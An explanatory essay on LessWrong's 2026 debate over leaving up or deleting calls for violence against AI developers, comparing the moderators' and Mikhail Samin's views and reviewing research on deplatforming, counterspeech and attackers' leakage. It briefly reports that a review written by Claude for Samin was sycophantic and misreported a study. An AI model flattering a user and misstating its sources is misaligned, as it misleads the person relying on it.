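| PauseAI's Discord server | Messages that call for violence or might seem to | Moderators | They warn or ban the user, and normally delete a banned user's messages |
| Stop AI | Violence by members, and talk of violence on its forum | The group | It can expel the member and alert the police |

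## The 2026 dispute over deleting or answering calls for violence

The dispute began when LessWrong's moderators left up a heavily downvoted comment that advocated killing people to stop AI. Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI-safety nonprofits, posted a screenshot of it on Twitter and then, on 25 May 2026, published a LessWrong post titled *There should be a discussion about LW's policy to allow calls for violence*. He disclosed that he and Oliver Habryka, the head of moderation, were already in conflict, and that Habryka had reacted to the tweet by banning him from everything he could except LessWrong.

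### What the policy allows

Habryka had earlier written that LessWrong did not ban people from discussing or advocating violence, and that anyone thinking of doing "something crazy" should post about it and hear the counter-arguments. Samin took this to cover any call for violence, however specific. Habryka replied that it didn't. He had settled only one general rule, that users may advocate violence in general terms against fairly large groups. He expected to decide other cases one by one and build a kind of case law, using the American test for incitement as a rough guide.

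He also said the moderators had already stopped the commenter from sending private messages. The commenter's profile invited "cofounders" to get in touch about cybercrime, and Habryka thought the team would probably ask him to change it. Samin, who had reported the commenter's messages and not heard of any action, apologised for misunderstanding the policy.

| Post | Habryka | Samin |
|---|---|---|
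| A debate about whether the time has come for a revolution | Allow | Allow |
| Volunteers discussing how to join the war in Ukraine | Probably allow | Allow |
| A call for violence against a large group | Allow if it is in general terms | Allow questions of principle but not specific calls |
| A profile seeking partners for cybercrime | Probably ask the user to edit it | Do not allow |
| An invitation to join an attack tomorrow | Very likely delete it and tell the police | Delete it |

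They disagree about much less than the original argument suggested. But Samin still wanted to know why the comment had stayed up, since he didn't think it was written in general terms and any reader could find its author's contact details. As of early December 2026, Habryka does not appear to have announced a policy change, so moderators still have to judge how specific a call for violence is.

### The case for leaving such comments up

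Habryka's main argument is about common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A reader who sees a call for violence with a very low score and several hostile replies learns that the community rejects it, and that other readers have seen this rejection too. If a moderator deletes the comment, nobody sees the rejection.

jimrandomh, a LessWrong developer, is hardly worried that advocates of violence will win anyone over, because LessWrong users are quick to write counter-arguments. The developer worries instead that visible censorship would make people think others are more sympathetic to violence than they seem. Several users agreed, and one thought that newcomers who assume violence is the answer to AI risk would take a ban as a sign that everyone privately agreed with them.

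Habryka also hopes to dissuade people from violence. He argues that almost everyone thinks violence is justified in some circumstances, so a person who is not allowed to discuss those exceptions may decide alone that one applies to him. Samin accepts that replies to a specific proposal may persuade better than general warnings, but thinks users could discuss a hypothetical case without anyone calling for an attack.

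Habryka said that if people in another community were calling for violence against him, he would want them to do it publicly so that he could take precautions.

The developer jimrandomh compared demanding that moderators delete a call for violence to demanding that the police destroy body-camera footage, and compared banning its author to stopping a suspect from speaking without a lawyer. Another user objected that the police keep much footage that the public never sees. jimrandomh conceded that taking a comment down is less serious than destroying evidence, but thought it was wrong for the same reason. The objection seems right about investigators, because moderators can keep a copy of the comment. But a copy doesn't help a threatened person who would have read the comment, unless the moderators also warn that person.

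### The case for deleting them

Samin fears that people already willing to commit violence will find each other, and he too isn't much worried about persuasion. LessWrong is an obvious place to look for others who fear AI, and a few people working together might be able to do what one could not. Even many hostile replies would not prevent this if one reader agreed with the comment and wrote to its author.

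He also doubts that the site can create the common knowledge Habryka wants. Supporting violence in public is risky, and senior members would keep quiet even if they did support it, so their silence is weak evidence of their views. Even opponents of violence censor themselves. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, for example, deliberately leaves out the best argument for the other side. Votes are better evidence, because they take less effort than comments and other users can't see who cast them, though Samin thinks some people might fear that their upvotes would be reported.

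A score alone can mislead, since −50 could mean that nobody liked a comment or that 950 points in favour met 1,000 against. Habryka pointed out that readers can also see the number of votes. If n people vote with an average strength of w points and the score is s, then

Points in favour = (n × w + s) / 2.

If 40 votes have an average strength of 2, a score of +2 means about 41 points in favour and 39 against, while a score of −76 means 2 in favour and 78 against. Readers have to guess the average strength, but they can still tell a divided community from a united one. Habryka rejected a proposal to display upvotes and downvotes separately because it would reveal too much about who had voted.

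Samin's objection about LessWrong's automatic rate limits is harder to answer. Persuading someone usually takes a long exchange, but the downvotes that show the community's disapproval also limit how often the advocate of violence can reply. The policy is therefore better at showing onlookers that disapproval than at changing the advocate's mind.

News stories about the firebombing of Altman's home mentioned PauseAI, although the suspect had barely taken part in the group. Samin expects far worse coverage if an attacker turns out to have advocated violence on LessWrong for months while the moderators left the comments up. He also thinks PauseAI would struggle more to keep its members nonviolent if a respected forum in a related community let them discuss attacks.

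A critic answered that harm was more likely to come from people quoting such comments out of context, and accused Samin of doing this by cropping the score out of his screenshot. Samin replied that his tweet had described the comment as heavily downvoted. Habryka has thought about making the score harder to crop out but hasn't found a design that looks acceptable. Another user doubted that outsiders would be reassured to hear that most of the community disliked its violent members. Deleting such comments is only a partial protection, since someone may take a screenshot first.

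Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy sets a stricter rule for Facebook and the company's other platforms. Meta removes credible threats and language that incites or facilitates violence, and tries to distinguish these from casual exaggeration. Meta's rule is a weak argument for changing LessWrong's, because LessWrong can usually count on readers who oppose violence to answer every call for it, while a company with billions of users can't.

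### Proposals in between

Samin suggested that moderators ask whether a sympathetic reader could use a post "as a starting point for action". A debate about using force against a burglar would pass this test because it would not prompt anyone to seek out a burglar, while a call to kill particular people would fail. One user objected that advocates would hint at what they meant, and that moderators would then have to decide who was hinting. This is a problem, but moderators would have to make much the same judgement to apply Habryka's distinction between general and specific calls.

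His other suggestions would keep more of the discussion:

- People who want to post about violence could use special accounts, and moderators could check each post for contact details before publishing it.
- Arguments with advocates of violence could take place in separate threads, hidden by default, where the rate limits would not apply.
- Moderators could take a comment off the page but keep it for the police, and perhaps let established users read it in the moderation log.
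- The site could survey experienced users anonymously about whether they support violence.

The third would take little new work, because LessWrong already publishes a log of deleted comments that shows who deleted them and often why. A survey would also answer the objection about silence better than any number of hostile replies. If 500 randomly chosen users responded honestly and none supported violence, the true share of supporters would very probably be below 0.6%. Some respondents would tick the box as a joke, so a result slightly above zero would not mean much.

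If the site announces that it will report people to the police, those planning violence will say less and other users will have less chance to talk them out of it, but if it promises not to, it becomes a safer place to look for accomplices. Samin supports reporting but thinks it would conflict with inviting people to post their crazy plans and hear the counter-arguments. Habryka's answer is to report attempts at coordination and debate general advocacy, which is reasonable as long as users can tell which of the two they are engaging in.

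### What happens when platforms remove extremists

Samin's post links to *Does Permissive Moderation Reduce Real-World Violence?*, a review that the AI model Claude wrote for him. It concludes that the evidence is strongly against allowing specific calls for violence, though not against allowing philosophical discussion. Samin called the review fairly sycophantic, and it includes advice on how to make his argument more persuasive. It misreports at least one study, stating that radical groups help moderates only when the moderates denounce them. In the experiments it cites, the moderates held peaceful demonstrations but did not denounce the radicals.

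Its main examples are forums like Iron March, a fascist site that closed in 2017 and whose users formed Atomwaffen, a neo-Nazi group linked to five murders. Iron March had moderators and internal arguments, but its members broadly agreed that political violence was admirable. On LessWrong, people who advocate violence meet almost only opposition. According to the review, Iron March's network committed most of its violence after the forum closed. The forum may have built a network that outlasted it, but the timing also shows that closing a forum doesn't necessarily stop its members.

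Peer-reviewed studies of bans are more careful, though none of those below measured attacks. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's 2015 ban on two communities, one that mocked fat people and one that mocked Black people. They analysed over 100 million posts and comments and compared the communities' members with similar users. Many more members than expected left Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%.

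Reddit banned nearly 2,000 more communities in 2020. *The Great Ban* (Cima et al., 2024) followed about 17,000 affected users over 14 months. It found that 15.6% left the site and the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average, as measured by software that scores abusive language. But about 5% of users, or roughly 850 people, became more than 70% more toxic. The average matters most for ordinary abuse, but the worry with violence is the rare person who gets much worse.

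People who leave one site may also carry on elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, examined two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. One was for supporters of Donald Trump and the other for "incels", men who resent being unable to find a sexual partner. The study found that both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving, but that the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation.

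Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, is a less encouraging case for advocates of removal. Its hosting company took it offline in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol, and it stayed down for over a month. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used browsing data from 112,705 Americans and found that active Parler users' total activity on fringe sites did not fall. Losing Parler made them more likely to visit another fringe site on a given day, by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones.

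All four studies are about removing a whole community or platform whose members wanted to be together. A LessWrong moderator who deletes a comment removes one person's remark from a site where nearly everyone disagrees with it. There may be no established community of violent AI opponents for the commenter to join instead. If so, deletion is less likely to drive people underground, but it would also break up very little, unless LessWrong is where such a community would form.

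### Whether replies change minds

The best evidence that answering works comes from a randomised experiment on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (Hangartner et al., 2021) compared users who got no reply with users who got an appeal to empathy for the people they had insulted, a joke, or a warning that friends and family could see their posts. Over the next four weeks, the appeals to empathy made users slightly more likely to delete old hateful tweets and slightly less likely to write new ones. The jokes and warnings had no consistent effect.

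Downvotes resemble the warnings more than the appeals to empathy, because they mainly tell the author that people disapprove. If the result also holds for calls for violence, a patient reply is more likely than downvotes to change an advocate's mind. It may not hold as well there, because someone who has reasoned his way to supporting violence differs from someone who insults strangers.

*Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (Garland et al., 2022) analysed about 180,000 political conversations on German Twitter. After volunteers organised to answer a far-right group, hateful messages reportedly fell from about 30% of the total to 25%. The paper makes no causal claims, and the share could have fallen because more people posted replies, even if no hateful user changed their mind.

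Neither of the studies above is about violence. A systematic review by Carthy and colleagues (2020) covered 19 studies of messages designed to counter extremist stories, and found no clear reduction in people's intention to act violently. *Does Permissive Moderation Reduce Real-World Violence?* finds no documented case of a would-be attacker being dissuaded by public argument. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because databases of terrorists contain people who attacked or were caught, and would not include someone who gave up the idea after reading a reply on a forum.

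### Attackers who announce their plans

Threat researchers call it "leakage" when a person tells others that they intend to attack. *The lone-actor terrorist and the TRAP-18* (Meloy and Gill, 2016) found leakage in 85% of 111 lone terrorists. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) found that about 64% of the 119 it studied had told family or friends that they intended to do something violent.

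These figures give moderators good reason to take calls for violence seriously and keep them. They don't show how many people who post such calls go on to attack anyone, because both studies started with known terrorists. If 1,000 people advocated violence online and one of them later attacked somebody, the police would have to investigate all 1,000 to be sure of finding him. Many of the warnings also went to relatives, not to a forum.

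Lone attackers are often less isolated than the name suggests. In *End of the Lone Wolf* (2019), Schuurman and colleagues argue that contact with other extremists, online or in person, is critical to lone attackers' motives and their ability to carry out an attack. This supports Samin's fear that violent people will find each other, but it gives less support to deleting what they write. Even if every public reply is hostile, an advocate of violence may gain an ally through a single friendly private message. The measures that best fit this research are therefore disabling an advocate's private messages, as LessWrong did with the commenter, and removing contact details from their profile.

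Leakage also helps only if people feel able to speak. Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the April firebombing, stopped posting on Stop AI's forum once he learned that it banned talk of violence. A more permissive forum might have drawn out a warning for the police or introduced him to an accomplice. Moderators can quietly hide a comment and still report it, but they may have nothing to report if a rule deters people from writing such comments.
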